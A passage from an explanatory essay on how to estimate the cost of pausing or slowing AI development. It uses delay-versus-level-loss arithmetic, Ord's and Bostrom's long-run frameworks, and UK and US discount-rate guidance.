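In 2030, just after the pause, revenue is a little under two years behind the no-pause path. If the pause caused only a shift, revenue would stay about two years behind, but the lag grows to about three and a half years by 2035 and about five and a half by 2040. Of the $174.6 trillion shortfall in 2040, $99.7 trillion comes from the two-year shift and $74.9 trillion from slower growth.

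That slower growth follows mainly from McCluskey's assumption that strict regulation comes after the pause, but a government could do either without the other. If accidents would have led to strict regulation anyway, that regulation belongs on the default path too, and the pause is responsible for much less of the gap. Anyone using a model like this to judge a pause should first check whether the later regulation depends on the pause.

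Even the $99.7 trillion figure is large because of the assumed growth. Without a pause, revenue is still growing by 40 percent in 2040, so a two-year delay halves it. At 2 percent growth, the same delay would reduce it by 4 percent.

McCluskey also estimates that the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, would fall by 27.5 percent as soon as a one-year pause began, compared with 27.8 percent for a two-year pause and 29.6 percent for a four-year pause. Making the pause four times as long adds only about 2 percentage points. The drop varies more with the regulation that follows the pause, from 24.5 percent if regulation allows three quarters of normal progress to 30.3 percent if it allows 30 percent of normal progress.

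McCluskey's model doesn't show that the length of a pause hardly matters for welfare, because share prices reflect the profits investors expect, and users can gain from AI that earns its maker little. The immediate drop also includes some panic, since he assumes that markets overreact at first. He calls some of his assumptions "fairly arbitrary", including that economic growth without a pause would reach 30 percent a year by 2040. The model usefully illustrates how a short pause can cost much more than shifting the benefits back by the same length of time, but it gives no evidence that lasting regulation would follow.

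### Counting the same loss twice

Because one loss can have several descriptions, an estimate can easily include it more than once. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, has a welfare formula that shows how this might happen. It covers open-weight AI models, whose internal parameters anyone can download. In one of the policies Commey compares, a developer first gives a model only to selected defenders, such as people who protect software from attacks, and releases it to everyone after a window of τ years. Apart from terms for harm and irreversible losses, the value of this policy is

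(b_P / ρ)(1 − exp(−ρτ)) + exp(−ρτ) × b_G / ρ − K_P × τ.

Here ρ is the discount rate, b_P is the yearly benefit during the window, and b_G is the larger yearly benefit after public release. The first term is the value of benefits during the window, and the second is the value of all benefits after it, discounted because they start late. K_P is a further loss for each year of waiting.

Commey's illustrative values are 0.35 for ρ, 0.17 for b_P, 0.34 for b_G and 0.10 for K_P. If everyone got the model immediately, the benefits would be worth 0.34 / 0.35, or 0.971. After a one-year window, the public benefits are worth 0.685 today, which is 0.287 less. The selected users' benefits during the window offset 0.143 of that loss. The formula therefore includes a net loss of 0.143 from waiting, even before subtracting the 0.10 for K_P.

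Whether the extra 0.10, K_P, belongs in the formula depends on what it covers, and Commey describes it only as a delay cost. The benefit flows b_P and b_G already include gains such as privacy, competition and local control. Separate terms cover harm while defenders lack the model and lasting losses from being unable to recall a released model. If K_P stands for the work of choosing recipients and running the window, it belongs in the formula. If it stands for the benefits the public misses while waiting, the formula counts them twice and puts the loss from a one-year wait at 0.243 instead of 0.143.

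A mistake of that size could affect which policy looks best. With Commey's values, the best policy is a window of 1.72 years, over which K_P subtracts 0.172, nearly four times that policy's lead of 0.045 over immediate release with safeguards. Removing K_P would only increase this lead, but with other values, where another policy wins narrowly, removing it could change the winner.

An analyst can avoid double counting by drawing both paths and measuring the gap between them at each date. Each loss in the estimate should then match a part of the gap that no other loss covers. In the growing stream, for example, the shift formula gives 162.6, which already includes the 98.5 for the missing first year. Adding that year again gives 261, which is almost the same as the correct figure of 260 for a catch-up to a level 5 percent lower, so a reader could not spot the mistake from the total alone.

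The same care applies to Clancy's $1.2 trillion, which already includes $479 billion for longer lives. An analyst who uses that total as the cost of a pause and then adds a separate estimate for deaths from delayed medicine would count some of the same lost years of life twice.

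## Choose the horizon and decide whether the end date moves

If a stream of benefits lasts forever, there is no end date for a slowdown to move. Most real benefits end at some point, for example when a machine wears out, a better drug replaces the old one, or the patient dies. If such a benefit starts a year late, it may also end a year late, or it may end on the original date. The delay reduces the benefit's total value much more if the end date doesn't move.

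### A year's benefits or a year's wait

Suppose a technology would provide 100 units of benefit a year for 20 years, starting now. At a discount rate of 3 percent, those benefits have a present value of 1,504 units. If the 20 years start a year late and run in full, users get the same benefits a year later, and the loss is 1,504 × (1 − exp(−0.03)), or 44 units. If the benefits still end on the original date, users get only 19 years of them, and the loss is 98.5 units. The difference of 54 units is the present value of the extra year at the end.

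In the same way, if someone catches flu in the first month of a one-year gym membership and the gym extends the membership by a month, their month of exercise is only delayed. Otherwise, they lose a month they paid for.

| Discount rate | Loss if the 20 years run in full | Loss if the end date is fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 100 |
| 1% | 18 | 99.5 |
| 3% | 44 | 98.5 |
| 5% | 62 | 97.5 |

If the end date moves with the delay, the whole loss comes from discounting, so an analyst who weights all years equally would find no loss. If the end date is fixed, users miss a year of benefits, and the discount rate hardly matters. Two analysts could therefore argue about the discount rate when they actually disagree about the end date.

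Whether the end date moves matters less for benefits that last a long time. For a flat stream that lasts T years, the loss with a moving end date equals the loss with a fixed one times 1 − exp(−rT), where r is the discount rate. At a 3 percent rate, delaying a five-year stream of 100 units a year by one year loses 14 units if the end date moves and 98.5 if it doesn't. For a hundred-year stream, the losses are 94 and 98.5, because an extra year of benefits a century from now is worth only about 5 units today.

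If benefits grow and the end date is fixed, a one-year delay costs users the most valuable year. Suppose the 100 units grow by 2 percent a year and reach 149 after 20 years. With the delay, users get the first 19 years of benefits but miss the last, which would have brought them 148 units. If an older technology gives them 100 units during the year of waiting, their loss before discounting is 48, roughly the final level minus the starting level, times one year.

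### Ord's framework

The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, applies this reasoning to the whole future of humanity. He draws a curve of how much value there is at each moment and measures the area under it. His main symbols are:

- v(t), the value per year at time t. Today's level is v₀ and the level at the very end is v_τ.
- τ, the time from now until humanity's future ends.
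- v̄, the average value per year between now and then.
- V, the total value of the future, which equals v̄ × τ.

What counts as value depends on the moral theory. For a classical utilitarian, v(t) is all the happiness at time t minus all the suffering. Ord needs only that value can be assigned to a time and added up. He doesn't discount future value, so a happy year counts the same whenever it occurs.

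An advancement moves the whole future curve earlier by a short time δt, so that humanity reaches every level that much sooner. To find what this is worth, Ord cuts the curve into three pieces. A is the short stretch just ahead of us, B is everything from there to the end date, and C is the stretch that would have followed if humanity had continued a little longer. Without the advancement, humanity gets A and B. With it, humanity skips A, and if the end date is fixed, it has time for C. The gain is C − A. Both pieces are narrow strips of width δt, so the gain is about

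(v_τ − v₀) × δt.

If the end date moves earlier as well, humanity skips A and never gets C, so it loses about v₀ × δt. In an essay for Forethought, Ord compares this to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps getting better, where the listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one fewer song.

Whether the end date moves depends on what ends humanity. An asteroid or the death of the sun would come at the same time however fast technology advanced. But if people were bound to invent something that wiped them out soon afterwards, faster progress would bring both the invention and the end forward. Ord doesn't try to settle which kind of ending is more likely.

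A delay is an advancement with the sign reversed. With a fixed end date, a delay of D years costs (v_τ − v₀) × D. With a moving end date, it adds v₀ × D, because humanity gets extra time at today's level before everything else happens as it would have done. (If life today contained more suffering than happiness, the extra time would be a loss.)

These results depend on what happens during the wait. Ord assumes that value stays at today's level, which he considers the most natural choice. For a pause on frontier AI, that would mean people keep what they have and nothing improves, though existing models might become more or less useful during the wait. The 20-year example gives a loss of zero because it counts only the new technology's benefits, and there are none during the wait. Ord finds a gain of v₀ × D because he counts everything people have, including each extra year of ordinary life.

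The formulas are approximations that work best when the level of value changes slowly. Ord calculates that if it changes by less than 5 percent a year, the estimates of A and C are within 5 percent for advancements of up to a year. Some AI forecasts involve faster change. In a stream that grows by 40 percent a year, the last year's benefits are about 15 percent smaller than an estimate based on the final level, so an analyst should add up the benefits along the actual path instead.

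### Why a longer future doesn't make a delay more costly

A delay changes only the two ends of the curve. In between, people go through the same levels in the same order and for the same time, so the length of that middle stretch doesn't affect how much total value the delay removes. A level loss reduces value every year, so it grows with the number of years. Ord calls a permanent rise of fixed size a gain, worth its size δv times the whole duration τ, and its opposite a loss. He calls a rise that is a fixed share of value at every date an enhancement, which is worth that share of the total value V.

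He also considers a permanent speed-up, in which humanity achieves in 100 years what would otherwise have taken 101. Progress speeds up by a factor γ, here 1.01. If the end date is fixed, the speed-up is worth about (v_τ − v̄) × (1 − 1/γ) × τ. If the end date moves, the speed-up reduces total value by v̄ × (1 − 1/γ) × τ, because people spend less time at every level. A slow-down is the reverse and is one form of growth loss.

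Suppose value rises steadily from 100 units a year today to 500 at the end. The table shows the change in total value, without discounting, for futures of 1,000 and 10,000 years.

| Change | 1,000-year future | 10,000-year future |
|---|---|---|
| One-year delay, fixed end date | −400 | −400 |
| One-year delay, moving end date | +100 | +100 |
| Level loss of 1 unit a year | −1,000 | −10,000 |
| Level loss of 1 percent | −3,000 | −30,000 |
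| 1 percent slow-down, fixed end date | −2,000 | −20,000 |
| 1 percent slow-down, moving end date | +3,000 | +30,000 |

A level loss of 1 unit a year is tiny compared with a year's delay at first, but it adds up to a larger loss in any future longer than 400 years. Ord's general rule is that, with a fixed end date, a delay is worse than a level loss if the delay is a larger share of humanity's remaining time than the level loss is of the rise from v₀ to v_τ.

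How much a delay loses can still depend indirectly on the length of the future, because a longer future may reach higher levels of value. If value grew exponentially until the end, a delay would have the same effect as lowering value by a fixed percentage at every moment. Ord doubts that value can grow exponentially for so long. If it levels off, the slow-down in the table would also do less harm, since it would matter only until then.

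Nobody knows the horizon τ to within a factor of a thousand. A typical species lasts about a million years, while the Earth should stay habitable for about a billion. We can estimate the loss from a pure delay without knowing τ, but an undiscounted estimate of a level loss depends almost entirely on the value we guess for it.

### Objections to the framework

Few effects of a policy last until the end of humanity. Ord allows for this by modelling an effect that fades over time or, more simply, one that stops at a chosen date. If developers fully catch up by that date, a delay loses about (v_e − v₀) × D, where v_e is the level the default path has reached by then. For example, if value would have risen from v₀ = 100 to v_e = 150 units a year by the catch-up, a one-year delay loses about 50 units. This loss is the same whether or not humanity's end date moves, so someone who expects a full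 catch-up by 2040 can leave distant events such as the death of the sun out of the estimate.

Losses that look permanent often turn out to be temporary. If one scientist doesn't make a discovery, another usually makes it later. Ord points out that farming began independently in at least five parts of the world, so whoever started it first probably only made it happen sooner. By the same reasoning, if a company abandons a line of AI research, a competitor may well take it up ten years later. On a scale of centuries, a permanent loss probably requires losing something people can't replace, such as a species, or making a choice they can't undo. But an analyst who counts only the next thirty years can't distinguish a thirty-year gap from a permanent one, so later recovery does little to reduce the losses in ordinary economic estimates.

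Another objection is that better technology might let people deflect an asteroid or survive a supervolcano, so a delay would leave them exposed for longer. Ord replies in the Forethought essay that there isn't much natural extinction risk to remove, and that progress seems to be adding larger risks. The first point is weaker than it looks. Suppose the natural risk is 1 in 1,000 per century, which is probably an overestimate given how long humans have already survived. Delaying full protection by a year then adds a risk of 1 in 100,000. If the future would last a million years, with each year equally valuable, that is an expected loss of ten years' worth of value, far more than would be lost from the delay itself. So the reply depends mostly on the claim that new technology creates more danger than it removes.

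The framework also assumes that all progress shifts together, which no real policy would achieve. A slowdown in AI holds back one technology while medicine, law and the study of AI safety carry on. Ord accepts that real interventions will shift some areas more than others, and that this unevenness can matter more than the shift itself. If some kinds of progress make an early end more likely, it could be good to delay those and bad to delay the rest. His formulas therefore give only the loss from a delay that makes everything later and changes nothing else, so they can't show whether slowing AI is good or bad. Anyone who expects a slowdown to do more than that has to explain how it changes the path.

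Finally, the end date may be uncertain. If p is the probability that it is fixed, the expected cost of a delay combines the two formulas:

p × (v_τ − v₀) × D − (1 − p) × v₀ × D = (p × v_τ − v₀) × D.

Suppose life at the end will be ten times as good as it is now. Delay then leads to an expected loss if there is more than a 10 percent chance that the end date is fixed. At 50 percent, the expected loss from a one-year delay equals four years of life at today's level. So someone who expects a much better future can be fairly sure that technology will end it and still expect a pure delay to do more harm than good.

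A more realistic calculation would include some risk of disaster every year, part of it tied to the calendar and part to the stage technology has reached, instead of treating the end date as wholly fixed or wholly moving. An extra year at today's level of technology brings an extra year of today's risks, including nuclear war. Ord notes that an advancement could be good even if it brings all later risks forward, provided it lets humanity skip the risk of the period it jumps over. Likewise, a delay could be bad even if it postpones every later danger, because people spend longer in a dangerous period.

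### *Astronomical Waste*

Nick Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) is the best-known estimate of how much a delay loses over the very long run. Bostrom points out that stars are burning fuel and nobody is using the energy. A civilization that spread through space could use it to support a vast number of people. Each year that colonization is delayed, some of that energy is lost for good, and the people it could have supported will never live.

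Bostrom's figures are for the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, which he takes to have about 10^13 stars. If each star could support 10^10 people and each person lived for a century, a century's delay would mean 10^23 fewer lives, or roughly 30 trillion fewer for every second. He also gives a much larger estimate for people who exist as computer simulations. A star might power 10^42 computing operations a second, and a human mind might need 10^17, so each star could support 10^25 minds. The loss would then be about 10^38 lives per century of delay.

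Despite losses on that scale, Bostrom concludes that a utilitarian should care far more about safety than speed, because an existential catastrophe would lose all of those lives, while a delay loses only a small fraction of them. In his example, reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

The arithmetic behind this is short. Suppose a settled universe produces F units of value a year for T years. A delay of D years loses F × D. Lowering the risk of losing everything by a share p saves F × T × p in expectation. The two are equal when

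D = p × T.

With p at 1 percent and T at a billion years, D is 10 million years. Bostrom says "over" 10 million because galaxies will last for several billion years. The size of the population, F, cancels out, so the result is the same whether a century's delay loses 10^23 lives or 10^38, provided both sides of the comparison use the same figure. The result does depend on T. If the future lasted only a million years, one percentage point would be worth a delay of 10,000 years, and if it lasted a thousand years, a delay of ten.

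Delay also loses resources permanently because the expansion of space carries distant galaxies out of reach. A spacecraft leaving now could eventually reach anywhere within about 16.5 billion light years, and that radius shrinks by about one light year every year. Volume depends on the cube of the radius, so the reachable region loses about 3 parts in 16.5 billion of its volume each year. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, puts the loss at about one part in five billion and argues that this relative loss is what matters. By that measure, reducing risk by one percentage point would offset the loss from a delay of about 50 million years. That delay would be shorter if other civilizations were also expanding and keeping whatever they reached first. If civilizations started about a billion light years apart and spread at nearly the speed of light, each year's delay would lose about 3 parts in a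 billion, and a one-point reduction in risk would offset a delay of about 3 million years.

In Ord's terms, Bostrom is describing a delay that fades. Colonization starts late and takes longer to reach its full extent, but the stars still burn out at the same time. Because the end date is fixed, each year of delay loses the difference in value between a year at the peak and a year at today's level.

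The conclusion depends on four premises: creating an additional happy person is good in proportion to the happiness in that life, people billions of years from now count as much as people today, the settled universe produces value at a roughly constant rate, and an existential catastrophe destroys nearly all of that value. On a person-affecting view, almost none of these potential people count, whether delay or catastrophe prevents their existence, so the trade-off has to be recalculated from the interests of people who exist now. Discounting changes the result even more. If the same constant stream of value started now and lasted forever, a year's delay would lose about 3 percent of its present value at a 3 percent discount rate. Reducing risk by one percentage point would then justify a delay of about four months instead of 10 million years.

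The economists Alexandrie and Eden (2025) argue in *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?* that extinction risk isn't special in this way in standard population models, because other changes can also have lasting effects, for example on how many people there are. This doesn't support the argument for haste, because a pure delay has no such effect on every later year. But if a slowdown also left the future population permanently smaller, the loss would grow with the length of the future, and Bostrom's comparison would no longer apply.

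### How to tell whether the end date moves

Estimates of AI's benefits usually cover a few decades at most. Their end date may be the year a patent expires or the last year in a spreadsheet, and is rarely the end of humanity. To choose between the two calculations, the analyst has to ask what would end the benefit and whether the slowdown would delay that event too.

| What ends the benefit | Does a late start move it? |
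|---|---|
| A patent filed before the delay | No |
| A patent filed on a discovery that the slowdown made late | Yes |
| The death of the person who benefits | No, unless the benefit is a longer life |
| The last year of a budget or forecast | No |
| Wear on a machine that someone installs late | Yes |
| A better product that arrives on its original date | No |
| A better product that is equally late | Yes |

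Whether a patent's end date moves depends on when the delay occurs. A patent usually runs for 20 years from filing. If a company has already filed when a slowdown holds up its drug, it loses some of its time to sell without competition. If the slowdown instead makes the discovery a year late, the company files a year late and still gets its 20 years. In either case, the patent's expiry mainly affects the company's profits. Patients keep the drug and usually pay less for it, so an estimate of welfare should include the years after expiry.

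The analyst chooses the end date of an accounting period, and it need not coincide with any real event. Clancy counts an income gain over 25 years, stopping when the average American retires. That date is fixed for the individual worker, because a late pay rise doesn't delay retirement, but it is a simplification for the country as a whole, since younger people go on working. Gan similarly adds up the services that customers lose over two years and over five.

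Stopping the count too early can make the loss from a delay look larger or smaller than it is. If the analyst of the 20-year technology stops after year 20, the calculated loss is 98.5, which leaves out the 54 units that users get back in year 21. If a slowdown instead leaves a lasting gap, stopping early leaves out all later losses. It is sensible to keep counting until the two paths meet or the remaining gap is too small to matter after discounting, and to use a shorter window only if the result barely changes.

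Whether delaying an AI model postpones its benefits or forgoes some of them depends on whether its successor is delayed too. Suppose each model is useful for two years, until a better one replaces it. If a rule holds back one company's model by three months and a rival's better model still arrives on time, the first model is useful for 21 months. If the rule delays every model by three months, each is still useful for two years.

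Delaying every model by the same amount still loses benefits, even if each is eventually used for as long as planned. Suppose people now get 80 units a year from an old model, and five new ones are due at two-year intervals, starting today. The first provides 100 units a year and each later one 20 more, so the fifth provides 180. If all five are three months late, people use the previous model for three extra months at each of the five changes and lose 5 units each time. Over ten years they lose 25 units before discounting, which matches Ord's formula for a fixed end date, (180 − 80) × 0.25. Taken separately, the first four models seem to lose nothing, because each is still used for two years. The whole loss seems to fall on the fifth, whose last three months come after the tenth year. An analyst who moved the ten-year window three months later to include them would miss the loss completely,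 even though people were worse off for three months at every change.

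## Choose the discount rate and the value of extra wealth

Two analysts who agree on the benefits, the length of the delay and the end date can still disagree about how much is lost by delaying, because they use different discount rates. There are several reasons to give later benefits less weight, and some don't apply to every benefit of AI.

### Reasons to discount

One reason is pure time preference. Someone with a pure time preference of 1 percent a year thinks a headache a year from now matters 1 percent less than one today, even if it hurts just as much and is just as certain.

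Future people will probably also be richer, and an extra $100 matters less to someone who already has plenty. This is a reason to discount future money, but not future welfare. If AI makes a drug cheaper in 2060, the saving will matter little to rich patients, but their wealth is no reason to give less weight to the pain the drug relieves.

Money can also earn a return. At 5 percent a year, $1,000 grows to about $11,500 in fifty years. A project that turns $1,000 into $2,700 over the same period therefore leaves people worse off than investing the money would have.

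Finally, a benefit may never arrive. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance each year of a catastrophe that ends all benefits. A benefit due in a century then has only a 37 percent chance of arriving, so its expected value falls just as it would at a discount rate of 1 percent. (The deaths of individuals can act like a discount rate too.)

An analyst shouldn't just add a percentage for each of these reasons. People grow richer partly because earlier people invested, so growth in wealth and the return on investment are largely two ways of estimating the same rate. The risk of catastrophe is a particular problem here because slowing AI may change it. An analyst who includes AI risk in the discount rate and also credits the slowdown with reducing that risk counts part of it twice. It is safer to leave AI risk out of the rate and estimate it separately.

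### The Ramsey rule

Economists usually combine pure time preference and growing wealth in the Ramsey rule:

r = δ + μ × g

Here δ is pure time preference and g is the yearly growth of consumption per person. The curvature of utility, μ, measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. If μ is 1, someone who consumes twice as much gets half as much welfare from an extra dollar, and if μ is 2, they get a quarter as much. Growth therefore lowers the value of an extra dollar by about μ × g percent a year, and pure time preference lowers it by another δ percent.

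The UK Treasury long used a pure time preference of 0.5 percent, a curvature of 1 and growth of 2 percent, which gives 2.5 percent. It added 1 percent for catastrophic risk, for a total of 3.5 percent. Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, reassessed these numbers at the Treasury's request. They recommended reducing growth to 1.5 percent, broadly in line with official forecasts, and raising curvature to 1.25, because recent evidence puts it between 1 and 1.5. They also subtracted half a percentage point because people who fear a severe economic shock save more and accept a lower return. The result is

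0.5 + 1.25 × 1.5 − 0.5 = 1.875 percent.

They warn against taking the rule too literally. After comparing the result with bond yields, a survey and other countries' guidance, they settled on 2 percent for risk-free benefits. They then added 1 percentage point, for a total of 3 percent, because a typical public project pays off most when the economy is doing well and people need the money least.

For projects that pay off mainly in a disaster, such as pandemic preparation, they recommend 1.5 percent instead. Different uses of AI could therefore call for different rates. A system that mostly raises profits in good years resembles an ordinary project, while one that speeds up vaccine development in a pandemic is closer to insurance.

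Health shows why it matters whether the analyst discounts money or welfare. The Treasury used to discount health at 1.5 percent, reasoning that a year of healthy life doesn't lose value as people get richer. Freeman and Groom prefer to convert health into money, let the price of health rise with income, and discount it like everything else. If that price rises by 2 percent a year and the discount rate is 3 percent, the effective rate for health is about 1 percent. A one-year delay then reduces the present value of a steady stream of health benefits by about 1 percent, compared with 3 percent for a steady stream of cash.

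### The dispute over pure time preference

Many philosophers reject pure time preference. Frank Ramsey, after whom the rule is named, called it ethically indefensible in 1928. A broken leg will hurt as much in 2126 as it does now, and its date seems no better a reason to care less about it than its distance from us. People may be impatient about their own lives, but a government that delays a technology also makes others wait, including people not yet born.

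Even modest rates have large effects over long periods. With a pure time preference of 3 percent a year, one person's welfare today counts as much as that of 2.6 million people in 500 years, compared with 12 people at 0.5 percent.

A discount rate of zero has awkward consequences too. If the future is long enough, even a tiny permanent improvement outweighs any temporary sacrifice. People today might then have to live in poverty so that their descendants could be slightly better off forever. This conclusion is less extreme when the improvement is in money, because rich descendants gain little from more of it, but not when it is in health or something else that keeps its value.

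Economists who favour observed rates argue that interest rates reflect how people trade the present against the future, whereas an official who picks a value for δ imposes a personal opinion. They also argue that if a government chooses a project that returns 2 percent over an alternative that returns 5 percent, it leaves future people poorer than they could have been.

This second argument is convincing only if someone would actually make the better investment and pass on the proceeds. A patient who misses a cure because of a slowdown doesn't receive the returns on money that investors moved from AI into housing. The argument from people's choices also has a gap, because people mostly save for their own old age and their children. Interest rates are therefore poor evidence of how much they care about strangers in 2200, and those strangers can't take part in the market.

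In 2003, the UK moved from a discount rate based on investment returns to one based on social welfare, according to HM Treasury. CETEx's *Response to the UK Government review of discounting in the Green Book* recommended keeping the welfare approach. So did Freeman and Groom, who found that the choice now makes little difference to the risk-free rate. In June 2026, UK government bonds with maturities of 15 to 40 years yielded 2.0 to 2.2 percent above inflation, close to the 1.875 percent from the Ramsey rule.

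The dispute matters much more for benefits already expressed as welfare. The discount rate for welfare doesn't include growth, only pure time preference and the chance of catastrophe. Someone who rejects pure time preference might reasonably discount welfare at 0.1 percent, but would still need a higher rate for dollars in a growing economy.

### Official rates in 2026

The UK government cut its headline discount rate from 3.5 to 3 percent in the 2026 Budget (University of York, 2026) and promised to review it every five years. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2013, last updated October 2026), which contains the UK's appraisal guidance, covers regulations as well as public spending, so it would apply to a UK law that slowed AI.

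Freeman and Groom also recommended lower rates for later years, 2.5 percent from year 31 and 2.25 percent from year 76. Delaying a benefit from year 50 to year 51 would then reduce its present value by about 2.5 percent instead of 3 percent.

US practice has changed twice in three years. Under the 2003 version of Circular A-4, the Office of Management and Budget's (OMB) guidance on regulation, agencies discounted effects on consumption at 3 percent and effects on investment at 7 percent. The Biden administration replaced both rates with 2 percent in 2023. The law firm Bergeson & Campbell notes that this rate gradually fell to 1.1 percent for effects in the 2160s and later. President Trump then ordered OMB to revoke the 2023 version and reinstate the 2003 one, which brings back the 3 and 7 percent rates. EDGI's *Changes to EPA’s COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy* mentions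 a legal objection to that order.

EDGI, which monitors US environmental policy, says that experts widely support the 2 percent rate. But *What OIRA Peer Reviewers Advised Regarding Notable Proposed Updates to Circular A-4*, by one of the experts OMB asked to review the 2023 draft, reports that most reviewers considered the draft's main changes on discounting ill-advised. Another reviewer, Cordes (2026), thinks research had advanced enough by 2023 to justify a substantial update.

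OMB also publishes rates each year under Circular A-94, and an analyst could easily use them by mistake. OMB (2026) states that this year's rates are for lease-purchase and cost-effectiveness analyses and don't apply to regulation or to cost-benefit analysis of public investment.

A one-year shift loses 3.0 percent of W at the UK rate or the lower US rate, and 6.8 percent at the higher US rate. A US agency that reports results at both US rates will therefore show one loss more than twice the other for the same delay. The old UK rate would give 3.4 percent and the 2023 US rate 2.0 percent.

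### How the rate affects a shift and a level loss

The discount rate determines the percentage by which a shift reduces W, but a permanent 1 percent level loss reduces W by 1 percent at any discount rate.

| Discount rate | One-year shift, share of W | Permanent 1 percent level loss, share of W |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% |
| 1.5% | 1.5% | 1% |
| 3% | 3.0% | 1% |
| 7% | 6.8% | 1% |

The two losses are equal at a discount rate of about 1 percent. The level loss is larger than the loss from the shift at lower rates and smaller at higher ones. For other cases, an analyst can find the approximate break-even rate by dividing the level loss by the length of the shift in years. A five-year shift, for example, causes the same loss as a 1 percent level loss at a rate of about 0.2 percent.

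W depends on the discount rate, so the table doesn't by itself establish that a high rate increases the loss from delay. For example, a higher rate lowers W for a stream of 100 units a year that starts now and lasts forever.

| Discount rate | W | Loss from a one-year shift | Loss from a permanent 1 percent level loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100,000 | 99.95 | 1,000 |
| 1.5% | 6,667 | 99.3 | 66.7 |
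| 3% | 3,333 | 98.5 | 33.3 |
| 7% | 1,429 | 96.6 | 14.3 |

The loss from the shift is about one year's benefits at every discount rate. It is a larger share of W at 7 percent only because later years' benefits are worth much less at that rate. The level loss, by contrast, shrinks from ten years' benefits to about seven weeks' worth as the rate rises.

If benefits grow, a higher discount rate greatly reduces the absolute loss even from the shift. Suppose the 100 units grow by 2 percent a year. At a rate of 3 percent, W is 10,000 and a one-year shift loses 296 units. At 7 percent, W is 2,000 and the shift loses 135. At 1.5 percent, benefits grow faster than their weight falls, so W is infinite and the analyst has to choose a horizon before comparing anything.

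Someone who reads that a pause loses "3 percent of AI's value" should ask how large that value is and which discount rate the analyst used to calculate it. Percentages calculated with different discount rates aren't comparable.

### How AI affects the discount rate

AI could change the discount rate by changing growth. With Freeman and Groom's numbers, the two half-point terms in the Ramsey rule cancel, so the risk-free rate is 1.25 times growth. If AI raised growth to 4.5 percent, which is within the range Moll and Imas suggest as a baseline, the rate would be 5.6 percent. At the 10 percent growth that Amodei considers possible, it would be 12.5 percent.

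The value of $1,000 due in ten years would then be about $830 with ordinary growth of 1.5 percent, $570 with growth of 4.5 percent and $290 with growth of 10 percent. An analyst who assumes 10 percent growth when forecasting AI's benefits but discounts them at the official 3 percent would value the $1,000 at $740, more than two and a half times the correct $290. Freeman and Groom found a milder version of this mistake in some UK departments, which assume one growth rate for benefits and another for the discount rate.

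A pause may lower the discount rate, both by slowing growth and by reducing how much companies borrow to build data centres. This can make a pause look beneficial for a bad reason. Suppose it permanently lowers growth from 4.5 to 2 percent, so that the discount rate falls from 5.6 to 2.5 percent. The present value of $100 a year forever would rise from about $1,800 to $4,000. The same payment would be worth more because the pause had made people poorer. If an analyst discounted each path at its own rate and compared the totals, the pause would seem to have created about $2,200.

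Interest rates might also show what investors expect from AI. The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates* that expecting very fast growth or human extinction should push up long-term rates, because people have less reason to save if they expect to be rich soon or to die soon.

UK bond yields show little sign of either expectation. With Freeman and Groom's numbers, the 30-year yield of 2.2 percent corresponds to growth of about 1.8 percent a year. Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), found that long-term US yields fell on average around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024, whereas rising hopes for growth should push yields up.

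This evidence is weak, because many other things affect bond prices. In November 2026, the Treasury Borrowing Advisory Committee's *Report to the Secretary of the Treasury* described US markets as expecting higher interest rates, and listed stronger economic activity, financing needs and disrupted energy supplies among the reasons. AI investment may well contribute to the first two, but an energy shortage would raise rates without it. Investors could also be wrong about AI. The yields mainly give analysts a reason not to combine a 2026 market rate with a forecast of explosive growth, since the rate probably doesn't reflect such growth.

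### When a change is too large for a market rate

An interest rate measures how people trade small amounts of money between dates, so it is a poor guide to the value of changes that would make everyone many times richer. Similarly, someone who would pay $10 for a pizza wouldn't pay $10,000 for a thousand of them.

Freeman and Groom advise against using a standard discount rate for projects large enough to transform society, partly because such projects may change the growth rate of the whole economy. They recommend analysing welfare explicitly instead. *Shaping the future under uncertainty* (2026), from the UK's professional body for actuaries (IFoA), includes technological innovation among the policy challenges that could involve change on this scale.

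To analyze an AI slowdown explicitly, an analyst estimates how much people would consume each year with and without it, converts both amounts into welfare with the same utility function, and adds up the differences. The utility function already accounts for the falling value of extra money, so the analyst discounts the yearly differences only for pure time preference and the chance of catastrophe. Using the full Ramsey rate would count the effect of growing wealth twice.

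### Jones's calibration

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) provides a utility function that works for very large gains. Jones starts from estimates that value a 40-year-old American's life at around $10 million. Spread over the 40 years that person has left to live, that is $250,000 a year. Consumption per person is around $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about six years' consumption.

Let c be a person's yearly consumption as a multiple of today's US average. With a curvature of 2, yearly welfare is

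u(c) = ū − 1/c,

where ū is a constant and being dead counts as zero. At today's consumption, an extra 1 percent adds about 0.01 units of welfare. One unit is therefore worth a year's present consumption, if every dollar counts as much as an extra dollar does today. Since a year of life is worth six times that, u(1) has to be 6, and ū has to be 7.

Yearly welfare can never exceed 7, because 1/c can't fall below zero. Doubling everyone's consumption raises welfare from 6 to 6.5, and multiplying consumption by ten instead raises it to 6.9. If AI would bring unlimited wealth immediately, but a slowdown delays it by a year, each person loses at most one unit of welfare. This matches Ord's formula for a delay with a fixed end date, (7 − 6) × 1.

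The loss is still large, at $40,000 each for 340 million Americans, or $13.6 trillion in total. Halving everyone's consumption for a year would be equally bad, because u(0.5) is 5. But the loss is finite, even though the wealth people are waiting for has no limit.

People lose less welfare from a year's delay if the unlimited wealth was due later, provided the economy would have kept growing without it. At 2 percent a year, consumption doubles in 35 years. People would then already have a yearly welfare of 6.5, so they would lose half a unit by waiting another year. *‘The AI Dilemma’*, a forum post that extends Jones's model, likewise assumes that the economy grows by 2 percent a year during a pause.

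Never getting the unlimited wealth would still be a limited loss if ordinary growth of 2 percent continued forever, because people would slowly approach the same ceiling without AI. With a constant population and no pure time preference, the yearly gaps below that ceiling would add up to 1 / 0.02, or 50 units per person. That is fifty times the loss from a year's delay, but only about eight years of life at today's standard. If growth stopped without AI, however, each person would lose one unit every year forever.

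### How much depends on curvature

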